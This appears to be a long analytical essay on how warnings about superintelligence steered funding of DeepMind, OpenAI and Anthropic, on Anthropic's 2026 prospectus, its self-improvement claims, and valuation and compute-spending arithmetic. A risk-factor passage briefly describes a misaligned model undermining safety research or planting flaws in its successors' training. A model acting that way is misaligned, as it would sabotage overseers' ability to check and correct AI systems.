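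Pulse.ng's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* uses the British company register to report the holdings at the time of the sale. Founders Fund had 4.49 million of 16.41 million shares, or 27%, consistent with a half stake diluted by later share issues. No single founder owned as much, though the three together had 31%. At a sale price of $600 million, the fund's shares were worth about $164 million. That is 73 times Thiel's first investment, though the multiple would be lower if the fund had bought more shares later. Investors could now point to a large profit from a company that was trying to build AGI, even though it had not succeeded and had sold almost nothing.

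### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Musk owned about 3% of DeepMind. In 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested only to keep an eye on what was happening in AI, not for a return. Mallaby traces Musk's alarm about AI to a conversation with Hassabis, whom Musk knew because Thiel had funded them both. Musk said people could escape to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI would build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

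Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had been reading the same warnings. In a 2015 blog post that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. That May he wrote to Musk, in an email that came out in later litigation between the two men, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman thought the danger made it more important who won the race, which gave him a reason to compete.

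Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but shared its assumption that a single project gave the best chance of safe AI. He imagined an elite team of scientists working in seclusion, something like the Manhattan Project. In 2015 he convened a safety board for DeepMind at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans, and then helped to launch a rival. Hassabis felt double-crossed, according to the passages quoted in *Book review*. Fear of superintelligence had added another team and some enmity, both of which are factors in the race models.

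OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so its first backers were donors who could not earn a return. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who was in AI-risk circles at the time recalls that it seemed crazy in 2015 to expect any profit from AI, and that donors probably never expected to see their money again. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with OpenAI's nonprofit status. OpenAI therefore raised money on fear of superintelligence before investors could buy a share of its future profits.

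### Paying for a say

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was a funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. It wanted a working relationship with OpenAI more than it wanted to enlarge the budget, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were already its advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

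Unlike a shareholder, the donor of a grant like this makes no money if OpenAI succeeds, and judges the grant by whether AI becomes safer. But OpenAI can spend the grant on developing AI faster. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that even a tiny contribution to the race could outweigh the good done by a board seat. A defender replied that the $30 million mattered much less than the signal it sent, because people worried about AI went to work at OpenAI and probably advanced its research far more than the money did. Karnofsky has said that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, but that OpenAI has also set useful precedents, and that it is highly debatable whether the company has done net harm.

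Tallinn and Musk bought shares partly for the access that came with them. Tallinn has explained his AI investments as a way to stay close to the builders and argue for safety from the inside. However, a safety-minded shareholder profits from faster development as much as any other shareholder. Such an investor may prefer that a careful company win, but the founders can spend the money before finding out how firmly the investor holds that preference. A 1% stake is also rarely enough to block a company's decisions.

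### A return of at most a hundred times

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the compute they needed. The Astral Codex Ten commenter remembers them asking AI-risk charities for money before they turned to investors. In March 2019 they set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. Later investors would have lower caps.

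OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The warning is quoted in a reader's comment on the technology site Slashdot. OpenAI was unusually frank in acknowledging that shareholders might never be able to collect.

In an interview in San Francisco in May 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. He said it had made investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return, which made the audience laugh. He defended the cap on investors' returns by saying that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could ever reach, and that no one group of investors should have that.

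The cap changes the payoff formula a great deal. With the invented numbers used earlier, the prize is $50 trillion, and the discount and the three chances multiply to 0.006. For each dollar invested at a valuation of $1 billion, and ignoring dilution:

| | No cap | Return capped at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the long shot succeeds | $50,000 | $100 |
| Expected value today | $300 | $0.60 |
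| Value of one more percentage point of winning | $12 | $0.024 |

Under a strict cap, an investor who counted only on the long shot would lose money at these odds. The investor would break even only if the combined figure were at least 0.01. A larger prize would make no difference, so the talk of light cones should not have influenced a careful investor. The cap also removes nearly all of the investor's payoff from racing, but not the company's, because the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would still receive the rest of the prize.

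A hundredfold return does not require superintelligence. Thiel put $500,000 into Facebook in 2004 and sold most of his shares in 2012 for about $1 billion, some 2,000 times as much. An early investor in OpenAI could have hoped for a hundredfold return without considering AGI at all. Microsoft, the largest investor of 2019, had a more ordinary motive. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues in a June email that he was very worried about how far Google was ahead in training large models. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's main supplier of cloud computing. OpenAI replaced the cap on returns with ordinary shares in 2025, after it had become clear how much a company could be worth without capturing anything close to all future value.

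### Anthropic's first rounds

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic. In May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested.

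Anthropic had no product at the time, but its founders had helped to build GPT-3, then the best-known language model, so an investor could have bought in for the team alone. But Tallinn, who led the round, had become interested in AI because of its dangers, and Anthropic presented itself as a company that would study those dangers by building the systems that posed them. In this case the warnings very probably did affect who received money, because they brought in backers who would have had little reason to fund another language-model company with no special concern for safety. It is harder to say whether those backers paid a higher price than ordinary investors would have, because nobody has published the rival offers.

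Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next round, of $580 million, in April 2022. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's most prominent donor. FTX and its affiliates supplied about $500 million of it. Bankman-Fried had spoken publicly about the risks of AI, but he also made hundreds of speculative investments, and the size of this one does not show whether he was motivated more by concern about AI or by profit.

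FTX collapsed that November, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake, nearly 8% of the company, for a total of about $1.3 billion. The biggest buyer was owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. The sale exposed a weakness in investing to gain influence over safety. The estate had to get the best price for FTX's creditors, and the new owners did not inherit whatever reasons Bankman-Fried had for investing.

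Anthropic's existence also seems to have sped up its rivals. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT in some haste in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Soon afterwards, Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war." By 2023 Anthropic was pitching investors on models that could automate large parts of the economy, and its backers increasingly came from outside the AI safety community.

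### Did Yudkowsky accelerate AGI?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. In a follow-up, Altman said Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

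Yudkowsky was by then among OpenAI's harshest critics, and thanking him for his help was a neat way to answer him. Altman therefore had a reason to write this that had nothing to do with history, but he also had first-hand knowledge of some of these points.

Altman's first reason is good evidence about himself, and his 2015 blog post supports it. Any influence Yudkowsky had on him came through writing, since Yudkowsky said in December 2022 that as far as he could remember the two had never met. But Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, didn't need anyone to interest him in AGI, because he had wanted to build it since he was 17, according to Shortform's summary.

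The accounts of DeepMind's funding partly support the second ground. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Thiel invested. But Hassabis had picked out Thiel a year in advance, Legg already moved in the same circles, and Thiel was a founder and backer of the Summit. Hassabis was also a remarkable salesman. Mallaby says that colleagues at his games company called him the Jedi, and that he once won funding for a game whose demonstration had crashed at a major festival. He would probably have reached Thiel without the introduction. It is much harder to imagine DeepMind's first round without the Summit or Thiel's existing interest in its subject, and Yudkowsky had done a good deal to create both.

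If Thiel had said no, DeepMind might have closed or shrunk in 2010, but it probably would have had another chance soon. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them OpenAI's future chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their tiny company within months. AI safety circles played no part in this. A DeepMind founded in 2013 would have found many more willing investors, though also more competition for researchers. The introduction may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by two or three years, and the field by less.

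The evidence fits an indirect influence by Yudkowsky on OpenAI's founding better than the "critical" one that Altman described. Mallaby's account centers on Musk's failed bid for DeepMind and his fear of Google, which came at least partly from Hassabis. Yudkowsky had helped to spread the general worry about AI, and had helped DeepMind get funding before Musk and Altman set out to rival it. Without DeepMind inside Google, they would have had a weaker reason to start OpenAI when they did. The early introduction therefore mattered for OpenAI as well as DeepMind, but its effect on OpenAI depended on the decisions of several other people.

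Yudkowsky did not want the credit. In 2021 he had written that OpenAI's launch hurt humanity's chances of survival by destroying the beginnings of cooperation between AI developers, and that nothing else Musk did could make up for it. Others in his community have answered that someone was going to build AGI anyway, and that it was better for the leading companies to have founders who took the danger seriously. Mallaby points out that every early lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. *Book review* disagrees with his conclusion that a race was inevitable, and puts more of the blame on Musk and Altman.

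Altman's "more than anyone else" is an overstatement on any of these readings. Hinton, Sutskever and the engineers who made graphics chips useful for neural networks have much stronger claims, because their work made the systems possible. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people warning about superintelligence gave the first people trying to build it a meeting place, a few early backers and, in OpenAI's case, a motive.

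Thiel has since turned against the people who made the introductions. In a September 2025 lecture, he said that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer," according to recordings described in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

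## Self-improvement in the frontier labs' case to investors

In early 2023, while Anthropic was raising its Series C funding round, TechCrunch obtained the company's pitch deck. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which quotes the TechCrunch report, Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a model, provisionally named Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the best AI then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months.

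Anthropic also wrote in the deck that it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This forecast put a date on the decisive lead in the investment argument and gave investors a reason to hurry. Anthropic did not explain in that sentence what would keep those companies ahead. Their AI might do more and more of the research, or they might earn enough from one model to pay for the next.

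The forecast alarmed some people in AI safety, who had understood that Anthropic meant to keep up with the most advanced labs without getting meaningfully ahead of them. Others replied that "anyone" might mean only new entrants, though that reading is hard to reconcile with a pitch about competing with OpenAI.

So far the strong version of the forecast has not come true. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, but attributed the lead to its early focus on business customers and warned that it could be brief. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI and others by the third quarter. The weaker version, about newcomers, has held up better. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a report for the data firm PitchBook, estimates that the company had raised $126.8 billion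 by June 2026, 25 times what the deck had sought. Few newcomers could raise that much, whether or not AI ever improves itself.

### Closing the loop

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. By then it was using the phrase "closing the loop" for the point at which AI takes over the work of building its successors. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published that June, said that this was not inevitable and that its timing was unknown.

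After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that closing the self-improvement loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If another lab automated its research first, that lab's models would improve faster, and Anthropic's customers could leave quickly, because most of them pay by use. Self-improvement therefore matters to Anthropic's ordinary business, and even a shareholder who gives no thought to superintelligence has a reason to want the company to race to automate its research.

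The plainest statement of the argument came in Anthropic's roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives to prospective shareholders. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, transcribed parts of the roadshow video, in which co-founder Tom Brown explains that the company tracks "total effective compute", its physical computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency gains its researchers have found. With a fourfold "compute multiplier", the company can use 25 units of computing power to train a model that used to need 100, or use 100 units to train a model that would once have needed 400.

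Brown told investors that compute multipliers build on one another and are hard for competitors to replicate. He said that as Anthropic approaches recursive self-improvement, Claude will find them by itself, "allowing the number of compute multipliers to grow faster and faster".

That last step is the difference between a good research department and an intelligence explosion. If each discovery multiplies efficiency by 1.5, a lab that makes three discoveries every year becomes 3.4 times as efficient each year, which is fast but steady. If it makes three in the first year, six in the second and twelve in the third, its efficiency multiplies by 3.4, then 11, then 130. The number of discoveries can rise like that only if the growth condition holds. Brown gave investors one encouraging example, in which a Claude model got the company's software running on a new make of chip in three days, a job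 that used to take dozens of engineers months. Adapting software to a chip is valuable but well-defined work, so success at it is weak evidence about whether new ideas will get harder to find.

A decisive lead also requires Anthropic to keep the self-improvement loop to itself, but it sells its research tool to the public. In June 2026 it tried to address this by quietly making Claude Fable 5 less effective for users who were developing frontier models. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison reports that researchers were outraged, and Anthropic backed down. The restriction would mostly have held back smaller labs, since rivals have their own models.

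### The risk factors

Anthropic devoted about 94 of its prospectus's roughly 300 pages to risk factors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI, without adequate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also described self-improvement as a risk, because its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. It warned that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Many of the other pages cover more familiar risks, such as minimum payments for computing, a dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Dario Amodei's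 reputation.

US securities rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Courts tend to be more forgiving of an optimistic forecast that came with specific warnings. A company therefore spends very little to add a warning that could save it billions.

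Anthropic had even less choice than most companies about whether to mention the risk that AI destroys humanity. Nolan points out that Amodei has publicly put the chance of this at between 10% and 25%. If Anthropic had left the risk out, any shareholder who later sued would have quoted him.

This makes the risk section weak evidence of either marketing or unusual candour, because Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warnings in it even if they put buyers off. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report, mentions the sceptics' view that a prospectus is both a disclosure and an advertisement, which is true of the document as a whole. No rule required the founders to open with a letter calling AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", or to predict, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes them,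 that it would change the economy more than electricity or industrialization did. Brown was also not required to present recursive self-improvement as a competitive advantage. These voluntary passages, which are about AI's power and benefits, are much better evidence of what Anthropic thought would sell shares.

Mowshowitz complains that the risk pages play down the danger. He writes that Anthropic mentions extinction briefly and impersonally, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

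The prospectus also discloses terms that could affect whether shareholders collect a payoff from superintelligence. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks. An investor relying on an enormous payoff would own a claim on it but have almost no say in how the company used it.

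### The November amendments

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of a risk factor that Anthropic revised before it sold any shares. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration in time, and that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

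The change from "might not" to "did not" has a plausible legal explanation. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for describing security problems as a possibility when it had already found one. A company is therefore safer disclosing that a risk has materialized than describing it as something that might happen.

To meet the threshold, AI-assisted research must double the pace of progress. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. This last condition is close to the premise that the speed-up compounds. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met this condition.

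Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and investors could not check those expectations. It did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. It had withheld some of its forecasts from published safety reviews because, it said, they could help other AI developers go faster. Its policy also has a second test, which is whether a model could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not seem close to passing that test.

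METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw more of the evidence than investors did because it reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed that threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR criticised Anthropic in both reviews for being too reassuring, which counts against the view that the company invented the acceleration to impress investors.

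The roadshow began on the day of the second amendment, so Anthropic presented the same trend to the same investors as both a danger and an advantage. IT之家 reports that Anthropic wrote in its first amendment that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a policy change to guarantee this. But Brown described Claude finding compute multipliers entirely by itself. Both could be true if Claude made the discoveries and people approved them, but the approvals would take time, and a rival that skipped them might go faster.

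### What the automation figures measure

Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. Later that week it published figures on its own use of AI in a post that also urged an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026). According to the post, Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, and the average engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. The first measures who typed the code, not who decided what to build. The second measures the volume of code, and a larger volume does not always mean better code. Suppose coding took up 40% of the time a research project needs, then became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same. The project would take 65% of its former time, so research would be about 1.5 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.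 Anthropic's estimate that AI was completing 26% of its research and development by August covers more than coding, but it also measures a share of the work rather than its speed.

OpenAI has given investors target dates for automating AI research. In October 2025, on the day the company completed its conversion to ordinary shares, Altman said it aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It also published the value of the AI that its median researcher used each day, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $600 a day, the yearly total is about $150,000 per researcher, but this measures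 how much AI the researchers used, not what they discovered with it.

A dated goal helps raise money because it gives investors a milestone to check and a reason to buy before that date. It is harder to judge how much the goal contributed to OpenAI's valuation. Rolfes compares a valuation of $852 billion with run-rate revenue of $25 billion to $33 billion, a multiple of 26 to 34, well above Anthropic's. The difference might reflect investors' faith in the automated researcher. It might also reflect the chance to charge OpenAI's huge consumer audience, most of whom paid nothing, or show them advertisements.

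OpenAI also filed a draft prospectus confidentially, on 8 June, and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that its listing was now likely in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, stock market investors cannot compare its legally binding account of self-improvement with Anthropic's. The two companies were meanwhile competing for money as well as customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes an early listing as an advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent.

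### What $965 billion requires

In May 2026 Anthropic's post-money valuation was $965 billion, roughly 20.5 times its run-rate revenue of about $47 billion. That multiple is high, but it does not by itself show that investors believe in superintelligence. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has a multiple of 24.8 in Rolfes's comparison.

Rolfes asks what Anthropic would have to earn in 2030 to be worth its price if it were simply a very successful business. The calculation can be reproduced in four steps:

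1. Investors want a return of 12% a year. After four years the company must therefore be worth $965bn × 1.12⁴, or about $1.52 trillion.
2. Growth then slows to 3% a year for good. A company like that is worth its next year's free cash flow (the cash left after all costs, taxes and investment) divided by 12% − 3% = 9%. This requires about $137 billion in 2031, and so $133 billion in 2030. Rolfes gives a range of $120 billion to $135 billion.
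3. If direct costs leave a gross margin of 40% to 50% of revenue, Rolfes expects 30% to 35% of revenue to end up as free cash flow. Revenue in 2030 must then be between $345 billion and $450 billion.
4. From a base of $50 billion, revenue must grow by 62% to 73% a year for four years.

Anthropic had been growing much faster than that, but Rolfes notes that no software company has kept up such a pace at this size. His other scenarios show how much depends on it:

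| | Bear | Base | Path that justifies the price | Bull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Under 35% | 40–50% | 40–50% | 55% or more |
| Revenue in 2030 | $150–200bn | $250–350bn | $345–450bn | $400–500bn |
| Free cash flow in 2030 | $25–40bn | $75–120bn | $120–135bn | $160–225bn |
| Fair value in June 2026 | $180–290bn | $550–875bn | $965bn | $1,150–1,650bn |

None of these scenarios includes a decisive lead or an economy run by AI. The base case falls $90 billion to $415 billion short of the price, and the possibility of an intelligence explosion is a natural explanation for the gap. Under the invented figures used earlier for the prize, the discount and the other probabilities, each percentage point of probability assigned to a decisive loop adds $60 billion, so a probability of 1.5% to 7% would close the gap.

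Several more ordinary assumptions would also support the $965 billion price. Rolfes admits that ending fast growth in 2030 is a conservative convention. If cash flow grew by 20% a year for three more years before slowing to 3%, the company would need only about $87 billion of cash flow in 2030. Revenue of $250 billion to $290 billion would then be enough, which is within the base case. An investor could also keep Rolfes's convention and give the bull case a 37% chance and the base case 63%. The weighted average of the midpoints of their ranges is also $965 billion. One cannot tell from the price which of these calculations an investor had in mind.

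### The listing at $83 a share

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range of $70 to $78, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% the next day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

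| | Value of the company | Yearly revenue at the current rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $183bn | $9bn | 20 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 20.5 |
| November 2026, at $83 a share | about $1,500bn | $68bn | 22 |
| November 2026, end of first day | about $1,750bn | $68bn | 26 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The first valuation dates from a funding round some months earlier, when revenue was lower, so investors paid a higher multiple than 20. The November revenue figure is a quarter's sales multiplied by four, which understates the current rate of a growing company. Even so, most of the rise in value between May and the offering matches the rise in revenue. At an unchanged multiple of 20.5, Anthropic would have been worth $1.4 trillion, which leaves about $100 billion for everything else, including the new cash it raised by selling shares. If its announcement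 about the acceleration threshold raised the offer price, the effect was small compared with that of its sales.

Scaling Rolfes's calculation up to $1.5 trillion gives required 2030 revenue of about $540 billion to $700 billion. The upper figure is close to Walmart's yearly sales. Revenue would have to grow 68% to 79% a year from its third-quarter rate. That is slightly harder than the May requirement, and the growth would start from a larger base.

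The prospectus had meanwhile settled some of Rolfes's doubts about margins. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, and it made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese business site's summary of the filing. Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The notes give their holders a right to shares, so they become a larger liability on paper as the company's value rises.

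### Ordinary growth and self-improvement

Investors who ignored the intelligence explosion still had plenty of reasons to buy Anthropic shares. The company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to 虎嗅网's account of the filing, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Rolfes attributes the company's advantage to the difficulty of replacing Claude once a business has built its procedures around it. He estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the difficulty of switching does not fade in the same way. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview before the listing, he again tied the company's prospects to how deeply it could embed itself in its customers' work.

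Amodei made a similar case in a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), saying he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre.

Those who took self-improvement seriously could reply that the multiple should have fallen. A company with $68 billion of revenue has less room to grow than one with $9 billion, so investors who pay a similar multiple for both must expect something to keep growth from fading, such as AI that keeps getting better at improving AI. Even investors who had bet heavily on the industry had expected less a few months before. The investment firm Coatue forecast in a leaked January 2026 presentation that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion in 2030, as Telugu Times' *Claude AI* reports. If that forecast proved exactly right, someone who bought at $83 would earn only about 7% a year, before any dilution.

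Part of the disagreement disappears when the premises are considered separately. Revenue of $500 billion probably requires much more capable AI. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, points out that the company told investors its systems might help to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease, a far larger business than selling help with programming. AI-assisted research could supply those improvements and also lower the cost of serving customers, since a compute multiplier saves money even if it never leads to another. The revenue forecasts therefore already include some self-improvement, but they do not require runaway self-improvement or a single company without competitors. Investors who believe the first premise and doubt the rest could still pay 20 to 26 times revenue.

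A disappointing quarter should help separate the two readings, since it should hurt a revenue story more than a bet on superintelligence. Anthropic had one just before its listing, when quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz writes that the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% when the third-quarter figure came out. This is weak support for the self-improvement reading, because traders already knew Anthropic had been through a difficult period, and growth of 47% a quarter, if it lasted, would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

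## The case for building compute ahead of demand

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating cost, and the company has to order most of it long before it knows how much it will need. A big data centre takes a year or two to build, and longer where power is scarce. Ordinarily, a company forecasts how many customers it will have by then and how much each will use. If it orders too little, it turns customers away or pays more for capacity elsewhere. Ordering too much leaves it with idle chips that lose value every year, and neither mistake is obviously worse.

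### Chips as researchers

Self-improvement gives the same chips a second use. A frontier lab already needs compute to test its researchers' ideas. As AI takes over the research, the lab also needs compute to run the researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

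With a fixed human staff, doubling the compute makes progress about 37% faster, because 2^0.45 is about 1.37. If AI does all the labour, and the lab keeps splitting its compute in the same proportions between AI researchers and their experiments, doubling the compute doubles both, and progress goes twice as fast. An extra chip is therefore worth more to a lab that has automated its research, even if its customer base hasn't grown.

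Tadepalli thinks this has already affected Anthropic. METR had attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI itself. But researchers who get more done need to run more experiments, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute as their output grew. After allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $9.7 billion for research and development and $2.4 billion for serving customers. The first figure may include the second, because their sum slightly exceeds what the company's quarterly accounts allow. Even then, research made up at least three-quarters of the total. Much of the research money paid for training runs and experiments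 that people designed, so it does not measure spending on an automated workforce.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs shift compute from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If the estimate also holds for one lab that runs short of compute while its rivals do not, that lab would fall about a year behind. In the earlier example of explosive growth, a three-month lead was enough to leave rivals far behind.

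### Asymmetric regret

Executives who defend very large spending often argue that overbuilding wastes money, but underbuilding means missing a much larger gain. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. His argument did not require superintelligence, because Google could use spare capacity in its other businesses.

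In the self-improvement version, the regret from building too little is far larger than the regret from building too much. The payoff formula used invented figures of a $50 trillion prize, a discount of 0.6 for the wait and an 80% chance that investors can collect. With those figures, certain victory is worth $24 trillion today if a decisive loop happens, so a company with a 25% chance of winning has an expected value of $6 trillion. Suppose spending another $200 billion on data centres that its customers do not need would raise that chance to 35%. If no loop happens, the company recovers $80 billion by selling or renting out the surplus.

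| | No decisive loop | Decisive loop |
|---|---|---|
| Build for expected customers | $0 | $6,000bn |
| Build $200bn of extra capacity | −$120bn | $8,200bn |
| Regret from choosing wrongly | $120bn | $2,200bn |

Overbuilding becomes the better bet when the probability of a decisive loop, *p*, satisfies:

p × $2,200bn > (1 − p) × $120bn

The two sides are equal when *p* is 120/2,320, or 5.2%. At the 5% that investors assumed in the earlier example, the extra data centres lose $4 billion on average. The scientist's warning raised *p* to 10% and cut the chance of collecting to 60%. The data centres would then gain $52 billion on average, so a warning could be enough to get them built.

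People who make this argument often leave out the probability of a loop. They compare the worst regret from building with the worst regret from not building, and choose the option with the smaller one. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. Under it, the company would build even if the chance of a loop were one in a million, and would fund any other project with a large enough hypothetical payoff, so the rule is a poor guide here.

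The break-even probability also moves a great deal when the other assumptions change:

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| As in the table above | 5.2% |
| Surplus capacity soon finds customers, so overbuilding loses only $40bn | 1.8% |
| Overbuilding bankrupts the company and destroys its $300bn ordinary business | 16% |
| The extra capacity adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, not ten | 75% |

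The last row weakens the argument most. If compute has little effect on who wins, an investor can be nearly sure that a loop is coming and still have no reason to overbuild.

Rivals' spending can also cancel out. If four equal labs each buy the extra capacity, each still has a 25% chance but is $200 billion poorer. A lab that held back alone, though, might fall to 15% and face the same $2,200 billion regret as before. All four could therefore reasonably build, even though they would all be better off if none did. Their surplus would also sell for much less than $80 billion if they all tried to sell it at once.

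The table leaves out the option of waiting to buy the chips. Land, buildings and power connections take the longest to arrange and keep their value for decades, while chips cost more and age within a few years. A company can secure the land, buildings and power early and delay buying chips until it has better evidence. This works only if self-improvement comes with a year or so of warning.

### Meta

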